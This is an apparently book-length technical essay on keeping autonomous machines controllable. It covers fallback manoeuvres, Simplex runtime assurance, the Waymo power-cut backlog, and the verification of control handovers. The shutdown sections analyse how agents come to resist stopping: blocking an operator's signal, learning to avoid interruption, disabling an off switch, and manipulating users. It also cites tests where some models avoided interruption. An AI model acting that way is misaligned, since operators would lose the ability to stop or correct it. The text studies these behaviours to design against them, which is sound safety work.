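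The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition is the best it could reach without the driving system's limits. If a car stops in a live lane beside an empty hard shoulder because its software can't change lanes, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. The expected condition is the better standard for judging a design, because the attainable condition sets a lower bar for a less capable system.

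The danger of a stop also grows with its length. As an invented example, suppose a car stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit in any minute. If a recovery crew takes 30 minutes to arrive, the total risk is about 0.3 per cent. If a faulty sensor makes driving five times as dangerous per minute as standing in the lane, a two-minute crawl to the next exit carries a risk of about 0.1 per cent, so the car should keep moving. But if the crew is five minutes away, the risk of waiting is only about 0.05 per cent, and the car should stay where it is. The fallback plan therefore has to include the recovery crew.

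A delivery company can prepare by marking its map with places where a robot must not stop, such as crossings, fire station exits and narrow gateways. The robot should enter one only if it can reach the other side without help. It therefore needs enough independent battery power and sensing to get across after a fault, which costs more than a spring-loaded brake. The standard *ISO 23793-1* (iTeh Standards, 2024) covers minimal risk manoeuvres, how a vehicle holds its standstill and resumes operation afterwards, and tests of takeover by a person.

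### A simple controller in reserve

If a machine's AI component caused the failure, engineers can't trust it to carry out the fallback. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, solves this problem with two controllers. The complex one, such as a learned navigation model, normally controls the machine. The simple one may only be able to brake in a straight line, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A small decision module switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in a state from which the simple one can't recover. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

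Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that used control laws from the older 747.

"Beyond rescue" has an exact meaning. Let S be the set of states the designer accepts, for example all those in which the car is not touching anything. Let φ(t, x) be the state t seconds after the simple controller takes over in state x. The recovery region is

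R = {x : φ(t, x) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0}.

R contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine in an acceptable state from then on. It is smaller than S, the set of all acceptable states. For example, a car two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 72 km/h is still in S because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside R because no brake can stop it in time.

At each check, the decision module works out every state that the complex controller could reach before the next check. The complex controller keeps control if all of these states lie in R. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately, while the machine is still in R. The same reasoning applies at the next check, so the machine never leaves R. The proof needs only a limit on how fast the complex controller can change the machine's state, which makes the method attractive for neural networks that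 nobody can fully verify.

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act after a switch. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole 0.4 seconds. The simple controller then brakes at 5 m/s². If v is the speed, T the total delay, p the acceleration and b the braking, the car needs

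d = vT + ½pT² + (v + pT)²/2b.

In the first 0.4 seconds the car covers 8.16 metres and reaches 20.8 metres per second. Braking takes another 43.3 metres, so the module must switch when the obstacle is at least 51.4 metres away. If the designer allowed only the 40 metres needed to brake from 20 metres per second, the car would hit the obstacle.

| Speed | Switching distance, dry road (5 m/s²) | Switching distance, wet road (3 m/s²) |
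|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 23.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 51.4 m | 80.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 107.0 m | 170.3 m |

The edge of the recovery region itself is at 48.5 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road. The other 2.9 metres allow for what might happen before the next check.

The same formula gives a maximum speed. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 60 metres away, the car must not exceed about 78 km/h on a dry road or 61 km/h on a wet one, or it could detect an obstacle too late to switch. Regulation 157 likewise requires the manufacturer to base the car's top speed on its forward detection range.

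Such a proof holds only under its stated assumptions. At 20 metres per second, a decision module that uses the dry-road figure on a wet road will switch almost 29 metres too late. If the module relies on the navigation model, it won't switch at all at the canal, so it needs its own sensors or an independent check. The brakes must also respond to the simple controller even while the complex one is still sending commands.

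Returning control to the machine needs a wider margin than taking it away, for the same reason that the robot's "needs help" state needed two thresholds. The system could return control only when the machine is well inside the region and a person has reviewed why it came close to the edge.

### When the machine takes over from the pilot

Simplex works equally well with a person in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies it this way to fighter pilots. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It deals with a receiver who is present but can't respond to a warning, such as a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn or who doesn't realise that he is diving at a hillside.

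The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. It does not check whether the pilot is ready or require consent, though the pilot can override it.

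A simplified calculation shows how late the system can start a recovery. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second descends 125 metres every second. Pulling up takes a little over 210 metres. If rolling upright takes a second, the manoeuvre must start about 340 metres above the ground. Each extra second of safety margin would add 125 metres to that height, and fighter pilots often have good reason to fly lower.

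Its designers therefore limited nuisance activations, those in which the pilot was about to recover anyway. In test flights, they studied how late pilots were willing to pull up on their own. They concluded that an automatic recovery would rarely bother a pilot if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. Their design priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid a collision.

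This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, though it seems backwards for a safety system. Suppose one flight in 100,000 needs a rescue and the system intervenes needlessly in one flight in 1,000. About 99 per cent of its activations would then be false, and pilots would soon turn it off and lose the protection.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin credit Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a training flight over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the jet out of the dive. This case is convincing because the pilot was unconscious. Some other saves are less certain, since a disoriented pilot might occasionally have recovered in time.

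The record comes from a relatively easy problem, because hills don't move, engineers know how an F-16 pulls up, and the sky above it is usually empty. A car that took control from its driver would have to predict the movements of pedestrians and other traffic, and it could hit someone during an evasive manoeuvre. Even for the F-16, the terrain map may not include a new mast and doesn't show other aircraft.

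### When everyone asks at once

A fallback that works for one machine can fail for a fleet. Suppose 100 vehicles each need help once an hour on average, and each request takes an operator an average of two minutes. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, which would keep five operators busy 67 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, about a third of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 24 seconds.

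Waiting times rise steeply near full capacity, so a manager who cuts one of the five operators or adds vehicles because the operators look underused could cause long delays. With 140 requests an hour instead of 100, the average wait grows from 24 seconds to five minutes.

If a storm or a power cut raises the request rate tenfold, the fleet sends 1,000 requests an hour to operators who can answer 150. The queue grows by about 14 vehicles a minute at first, then levels off because waiting vehicles send no new requests. If each moving vehicle needs help every six minutes, the fleet settles with about 15 vehicles moving, 5 receiving help and 80 waiting, each for about 32 minutes. After conditions return to normal, the operators need most of another hour to clear the queue.

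Hiring for the worst day would take 50 operators, 45 of whom would usually have nothing to do. The company can plan to reduce the demand instead:

- It can answer a shared question once for every vehicle that asks it.
- It can put a vehicle that is blocking an ambulance ahead of one in a car park.
- It can stop sending vehicles out when the request rate rises, before the queue does.
- It can have vehicles park while they still know how to.

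The last two measures work only if they are used early, because a vehicle already waiting for help in the middle of a junction may need an operator even to park.

### The San Francisco power cut

This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This is less than a full transfer of control because the car still does the driving, but it has to wait for the worker's answer.

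Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. According to Waymo's fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), signals began to fail at about noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

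Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark signals, since traffic jams and other drivers caused some of them.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were there, and the authority probably counted each stop as a separate taxi. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage. The authority also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, and that one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The filing leaves out these incidents.

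City staff then had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. The emergency route therefore failed at the same time as the ordinary one, when the city most needed it. A separate team for the hotline would have made this less likely.

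Each car did roughly what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure, and described the episode as a failure of operational management. His description seems fair, because one car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds stopping for the same reason can block traffic across a city. The decision to withdraw the cars belonged to people who could see the whole fleet, and they made it almost an hour after the requests surged.

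Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This removes a check that Waymo introduced early on as a precaution, and how safe that is depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions on their own. Both changes address power cuts, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause a surge of other kinds of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.

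## Making sure the system accepts intervention

Waymo's stalled cars were waiting for an instruction and would presumably have followed it. The second condition for controllability can also fail when a command arrives and the machine does not carry it out. ISO/IEC lists "system defection" among the possible causes of an out of control state, along with communication interruption, resource limitation and security. It does not define "defection", which may just mean a defect, but the word also fits a fully working system that avoids a stop command because it calculates that continuing scores higher.

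### Why a goal can conflict with a stop command

Take a delivery robot whose software chooses whatever gives the most expected deliveries. It has 20 left today, and there is a 10 per cent chance that an operator will call it in before it starts, so its expected total is 18. If it can block the operator's signal by giving up one delivery, its expected total rises to 19, so the software will block the signal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The software doesn't need a survival instinct to block the signal, because being called in would stop the robot from making its deliveries.

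*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a formal argument that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The argument treats shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. For example, if an agent can settle permanently in any of 100 states, including shutdown, and their rewards are random, shutdown will have the highest reward only 1 per cent of the time, and the best plan will avoid it in all other cases.

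Developers don't choose rewards at random, though, and training shapes behaviour in new situations too. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses this point against a related theorem, which assumes that training doesn't limit what an agent does in situations it has never met. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a robot that has learned to obey stop commands on pavements would probably obey them on a bridge.

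The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion without random rewards. In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if its choices favour the first. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects to happen if it is shut down. One assumption is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button itself, only about the results.

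Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes may prefer to comply.

Thorstad asks whether shutdown problems support fears of an existential catastrophe, and he finds the case incomplete. A robot's designer has reason to worry about smaller failures, since a single ignored command near a road could kill someone. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some of which Thorstad reviews, most models generally complied when interrupted, but a few capable ones often avoided interruption unless their instructions were very clear.

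### Learning from interruptions without learning to avoid them

A machine trained by trial and reward can learn to avoid interruption even if its designers chose the right reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, fetching earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

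Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it does not look like part of the task. If π is the learned policy, the agent's actual behaviour after a history h is

θI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + [1 − θI(h)] · π(a | h).

This is the probability of taking action a. I(h) specifies when an interruption should start, for example when the operator sends a signal. The interruption policy, π_INT, might be "stand still", and θ is the probability that the agent then follows it.

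A learned policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, there is some schedule of θ rising towards 1 under which the policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent may be interrupted repeatedly, but it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, points out that designers can add an override to any policy; the difficulty lies in what the agent learns afterwards.

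Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s. After earning a reward r and arriving in state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

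The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses a small example that can be adapted to the grocery robot. The robot earns 0.9 at every step on a back street, where nobody stops it. It earns 1 at every step on the main street, but an operator may stop it at the second step, which then earns 0. With γ = 0.5, the back street is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, and the main street is worth 2 without interruptions.

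Once the robot is on the main street, driving on is worth 2. Standing still is worth 1, because it earns no reward now and the 2 from driving on afterwards is discounted by half. Q-learning's target for entering the main street is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not the operator intervenes. Sarsa's target is also 2 if the robot drives on, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if the operator stops it. If she stops it half the time, the average is 1.75 at first and then falls further. A robot using Sarsa therefore learns to take the street where nobody can stop it, because that street is worth 1.8.

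The repair is small. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" draws a′ from the robot's own learned policy, ignoring the action that the operator imposed.

The proof for these methods assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks suitably. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that can drive into a canal and not get out breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

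The value of θ must also stay below 1 during learning, or the agent might never explore what happens in situations where people interrupt it. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but slows exploration. The theorem therefore applies more to training a machine than to building its stop button.

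*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that the solution relies on the stop overriding the agent's action. If a brake holds the wheels while the learning software records "drive", the software will learn that driving on the main street achieves nothing, and even Q-learning will come to avoid that street. The brake's controller should therefore report the action as "stop". Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted journeys from the training data instead can introduce another bias.

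Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same could be done for methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, as unsafe in this sense without modification. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy". These labels do not reliably predict how a method responds to intervention, so a designer has to check the particular algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, while other on-policy methods do not.

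The robot should behave differently when an interruption is planned. If the operator always shuts it down at 2 am, it should not set off with frozen food at 1.55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution, because a safely interruptible agent acts as if the shutdown will not happen.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to give a machine an incentive not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot aims to maximise an action's value to a person but is unsure what that value is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

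Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case applies and chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible.

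If she makes the wrong choice at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

(1 − e) × 7 − e × 6 = 7 − 13e.

Deferring is better than acting when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. At e = 0.5 her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 0.5. The robot gains from deferring only because her decision carries information about what she wants.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 4.4.

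The game also includes no penalty for taking up her attention. If asking her reduces the payoff by 3, deferring is better than acting only while her error rate is below 23 per cent.

A robot that is sure of its estimate has much less reason to defer. The table keeps the values at +10 and −20 and changes only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good:

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is better |
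|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

The robot's estimate may be wrong. If it puts the chance that its action is good at 99 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent, it will bypass a person who errs 3 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth 1 on average, whereas deferring to her would have been worth 6.6. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person is not fully rational.

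Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then ask about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the required level of uncertainty as a fine balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Deferring to a person is not always right, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Requiring the human controller to be authorised, as ISO/IEC does, handles this case more simply than calculating the child's error rate.

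They also acknowledge that, in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of that information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then make the decision itself.

### When the machine has private information

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that would delete some files for a user. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

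| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing the type of code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no policy does better, so the assistant should act without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

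If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that if she still lacks some of that knowledge, giving her more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited message can have the same effect.

The problem is solved if the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has. She will then agree only in the two good cases, and always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. A machine that represents its state fully to its controller, as the first condition for controllability requires, can therefore have less reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, free feedback and a rational person, so their results show what can happen but not how often.

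### What counts as human control

Obedience alone doesn't put a person in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could ignore a request to stop and open a new window, but it could also steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request. They define several properties that separate these problems:

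| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The system shuts down whenever the person requests it |
| Vigilance | The person requests shutdown whenever, given her information, continuing has a lower expected value |
| Caution | Shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero, the neutral level |
| Shutdown instructability | The system is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the person is vigilant |
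| Shutdown alignment | The system shuts down whenever a vigilant person would request it, whether or not she does |
| Non-obstruction | The result remains at least as good as shutdown if the person's values and behaviour change in specified ways |

Obedience can be written as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it created have done so. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside the causal model, so the system must obey even in situations where the person would not normally ask it to shut down. A tester can check this by sending shutdown requests at unexpected moments.

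Without a requirement of caution, a system could become so important to a hospital's power supply that switching it off would endanger patients. A vigilant manager would then never ask it to stop, so it could run indefinitely while remaining obedient.

Any shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned, but some shutdown aligned systems are not shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she wants and does the opposite of what she said. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down when it should, but if she changes her mind and wants it to obey, it won't. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction for all changes that leave the person vigilant. This is a strong argument for preferring a system that follows instructions to one that correctly guesses what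 the person wants.

The definitions are hard to satisfy. Vigilance has to hold with probability 1, and both vigilance and caution depend on what the person truly values. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that guarantees all three parts of shutdown instructability, but it needs this information as an input. They acknowledge that designers who had the person's full utility function could instead tell the system to maximise it.

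### Agents indifferent to when they are shut down

Another approach, utility indifference, removes the gain from avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot that expects to earn 12 more points today receives 12 points if an operator stops it, so it has no reason to avoid the stop or provoke one.

The compensation is hard to set correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the compensation matches only what the robot expects to earn once it is within reach of the button, the robot may still prefer a route that avoids the button. If the compensation always matches what the robot would earn by avoiding shutdown, the robot is indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, and the theory doesn't determine which it will do. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent has no incentive to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, or to avoid creating helpers that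 ignore stop commands.

A variant called causal indifference makes the agent plan both for receiving a stop request and for not receiving one, as if its actions could not affect which occurs. This gives the agent a reason to keep its brake working and its helpers obedient, but no reason to tell the operator about a problem that would lead her to request a stop.

In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a newer proposal, which Thorstad describes. Their agents should have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that a longer run is neither better nor worse than a shorter one. The researchers trained agents in small grid worlds where the agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the run. They scored an agent's neutrality as

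−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when each occurs half the time. They also measured "usefulness" by comparing the coins collected in each run with the most that an agent could collect in a run of that length. The agents learned to score nearly perfectly on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If a short run yields at most one coin and a long run yields nine, an ordinary agent will press the button for the long run and collect nine. A neutral agent will press it only half the time and collect five on average, yet still get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

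This drawback is real, but its size depends on how often a longer run is valuable and who should decide to extend it. A delivery company could let its operators make that decision. The neutral agent in this example still postpones its own shutdown half the time, which is a bigger problem for controllability. It no longer favours delay, which removes one motive for resistance, but the designer still has to train it to obey a stop command.

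### A stop that needs no cooperation

In the off-switch game, the robot can bypass the person because one of its options disables the switch. A designer can remove that option by putting the brake on a circuit that the robot's navigation software can't reach. Carey and Everitt's model covers this case, in which the person's request shuts the machine down directly, whatever the agent decides. For a software agent, the user can revoke its login, or a separate program can end its process. The agent must not have permission to change either control.

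A separate stop doesn't depend on the model's goals, training or estimate of the operator's error rate, but someone, or some other device, must detect that the machine needs stopping. Suppose the brake works 99.9 per cent of the time but the operator notices only 60 per cent of dangerous situations. Together they stop the robot in just under 60 per cent of those situations. A perfect brake would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a sensor that raised detection to 80 per cent would add about 20 points.

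If an operator's information comes only from the AI system, the system can still influence whether she stops it. If it scores higher by continuing, it also scores higher when reassuring reports keep her from stopping it. ISO/IEC defines observation as measuring or otherwise determining a system's state, which lets designers use sources other than the system's own reports, such as a robot's wheel sensors or a mail server's log of what an agent sent.

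Carey and Everitt point out that suddenly cutting a system's power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. An orderly shutdown, in which the system finishes or returns its open tasks, needs some cooperation from the system. The designer can combine the two methods by giving the system a short time to comply before cutting the power. For the grocery robot, the operator's command would first go to the software, and if the wheel sensors still detected movement after two seconds, the separate circuit would apply the brake.

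## Verifying the transfer mechanism

A separate brake circuit can stop a robot when its software fails to respond to a stop command, but it also adds a switch that can fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems adds its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms typically under-represents. Engineers therefore have to check the transfer mechanism itself, preferably before anyone depends on it.

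Verification checks the mechanism against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification suits real operators on real pavements. Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 has separate headings for functional testing, non-functional testing and the output of verification, and an annex gives an example of the documentation. The methods that follow are standard in software and safety engineering and are not ISO/IEC's own.

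### A matrix of 180 cases

Functional tests check what the mechanism does. For the grocery robot, a tester can combine:

- six states: in its bay, waiting at a door, driving, driving with a weak link, stuck, and halted by an emergency stop
- three control points: steering and speed, the route, and the lid lock
- two directions: from software to operator, and from operator to software
- five fault conditions: no fault, a delayed message, a lost link, a repeated request, and simultaneous claims to control

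This gives 6 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 180 cases. Most of them need fault injection, in which the tester deliberately causes a fault and observes the response. A small program between the robot and the operator's computer can hold back, drop or copy messages. If the robot is driving and its software is handing steering and speed to an operator, the five conditions might look like this:

| Condition | What the tester does | Expected result |
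|---|---|---|
| No fault | Lets the transfer run | The robot obeys the operator and ignores steering from the software |
| Delayed message | Holds back a steering command until a colleague has taken over | The robot rejects the command |
| Lost link | Cuts the link just before the confirmation reaches the operator | The robot begins to stop within two seconds |
| Repeated request | Sends the operator's acceptance twice | One transfer and one log entry |
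| Simultaneous claims | Releases two operators' acceptances together | One operator gets control, and the other's screen shows a refusal |

A link can drop at any point in a handover, so the tester should cut it after each message in turn, much as KC and Budathoki interrupted programming agents at fixed points. The tester should also use a program to send simultaneous claims to control, because two people clicking by hand will rarely click in the same millisecond.

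On a real robot, someone has to reset the scene after each test, so the tester may want fewer cases. If all three control points use the same transfer software, the faults mainly test that software. She can then run every fault in every state for steering and speed, but only in the driving state for the route and the lid lock. This removes 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 80 cases and leaves 100. If the lid lock has its own code, she still has to run its cases in every state.

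She shouldn't remove a case just because the specification forbids the transfer. After an emergency stop, for example, the software must not take the steering back from the operator. Five of the 180 cases cover this, and in each the robot should refuse.

The matrix covers only one fault at a time. The four faults form six pairs, so testing every pair would add 36 × 6 = 216 cases. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) dealt with a similar growth in combinations by considering only those within the scope of the car safety standard ISO 26262. For the robot, it would be sensible to test only pairs with a common cause. For example, a weak signal delays messages, and an operator who gets no response is likely to click again.

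Testers also need to choose the timing of each fault. If the robot must stop after two seconds without a valid command, delays of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds test the limit better than delays of one and ten. For any controller that switches at a threshold, a tester would similarly try values just above and below it. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes such a controller, which accepts a driver's acceleration, warns the driver, or brakes, depending on the predicted gap and time to collision.

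Non-functional tests check how fast the mechanism works, how much load it can handle and which intruders it can keep out. If the wheels have to stop within one second, the tester should measure this with the robot's processor busy and its battery low, and report the slowest result as well as the average. For security, *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) describes a drone handover in which the drone and its new ground station both receive a new session key. A tester should check that the old station's key stops working. Another scheme in the same paper assumes that the servers that grant authority are always reachable, so a tester should switch one off halfway through a handover.

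The record of each test should include the software version, the four choices from the matrix, and the expected and observed results. If it contains only the word "passed", nobody can tell later whether an update has made the result obsolete.

### Checking every order of events

Even 180 tests cover only a few of the orders in which events can happen. A model checker covers all of them, but only in a model of the system. As *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, an engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and transitions, and writes each requirement in a precise logical language. The model checker then searches for a run of the model that violates a requirement, and either produces one, called a counterexample, or establishes that none exists.

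Suppose a robot asks for help, an operator accepts, and the request expires if no acceptance arrives in time. A small model needs three variables:

- the robot's record: software in control, software in control with a request open, or operator in control
- the operator's screen: blank, "help needed" or "you have control"
- the acceptance message: in transit or not

In this model, requests and confirmations reach the screen instantly, but an acceptance may arrive late or get lost. When an acceptance arrives, the robot records the operator as the holder of control and sends her a confirmation. Her screen ignores confirmations for requests that have expired.

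There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, of which the system can reach six. The engineer checks the property that whenever the robot records the operator as the holder, her screen shows that she has control:

□(record = operator → screen = "you have control").

The box means "always". The checker finds a counterexample in four steps:

| Event | Robot's record | Operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks for help | Software, request open | "Help needed" |
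| The operator accepts, but her message is slow | Software, request open | "Help needed" |
| The request expires | Software | Blank |
| The acceptance arrives | Operator | Blank |

The robot now takes steering commands only from someone who thinks the request has lapsed.

Making the robot ignore acceptances when no request is open is enough to make the property hold, but the robot could still ask for help again while an old acceptance is on its way. It would then treat the old message as an answer to the new request and give control to an operator who may have turned to another robot. The property allows this because her screen does show "you have control". To catch the fault, the engineer has to add a second property, that an operator gains control only by accepting the current request, and let the model distinguish current acceptances from old ones. Numbering the requests fixes the fault,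 just as numbering the transfers lets the robot reject late steering commands.

The engineer can also check that every request eventually closes:

□(request open → ◇ request closed),

where the diamond means "eventually". A counterexample to this property is an endless loop, in which the operator accepts, the message gets lost, she accepts again, and so on. The checker will report the loop unless the engineer adds the assumption that the robot's timer always runs out in the end. The proof then depends on the timer.

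The proof also can't show whether a transfer is quick enough, because the model has no clock. The model's request numbers never run out, but a real counter with 256 values would start again, and a very late acceptance could then match a new request. The model also omits the operator, who may not be looking at her screen. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a sensible division of labour, in which proof covers every situation in the model and testing provides evidence that the model works as expected.

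The number of states to check also limits verification, because it multiplies with each added robot, just as it does with each added measurement that is divided into bands. Engineers therefore usually check one transfer at a time, which can miss faults that appear only when several robots need the same operator at once.

### Two vehicles and a drone

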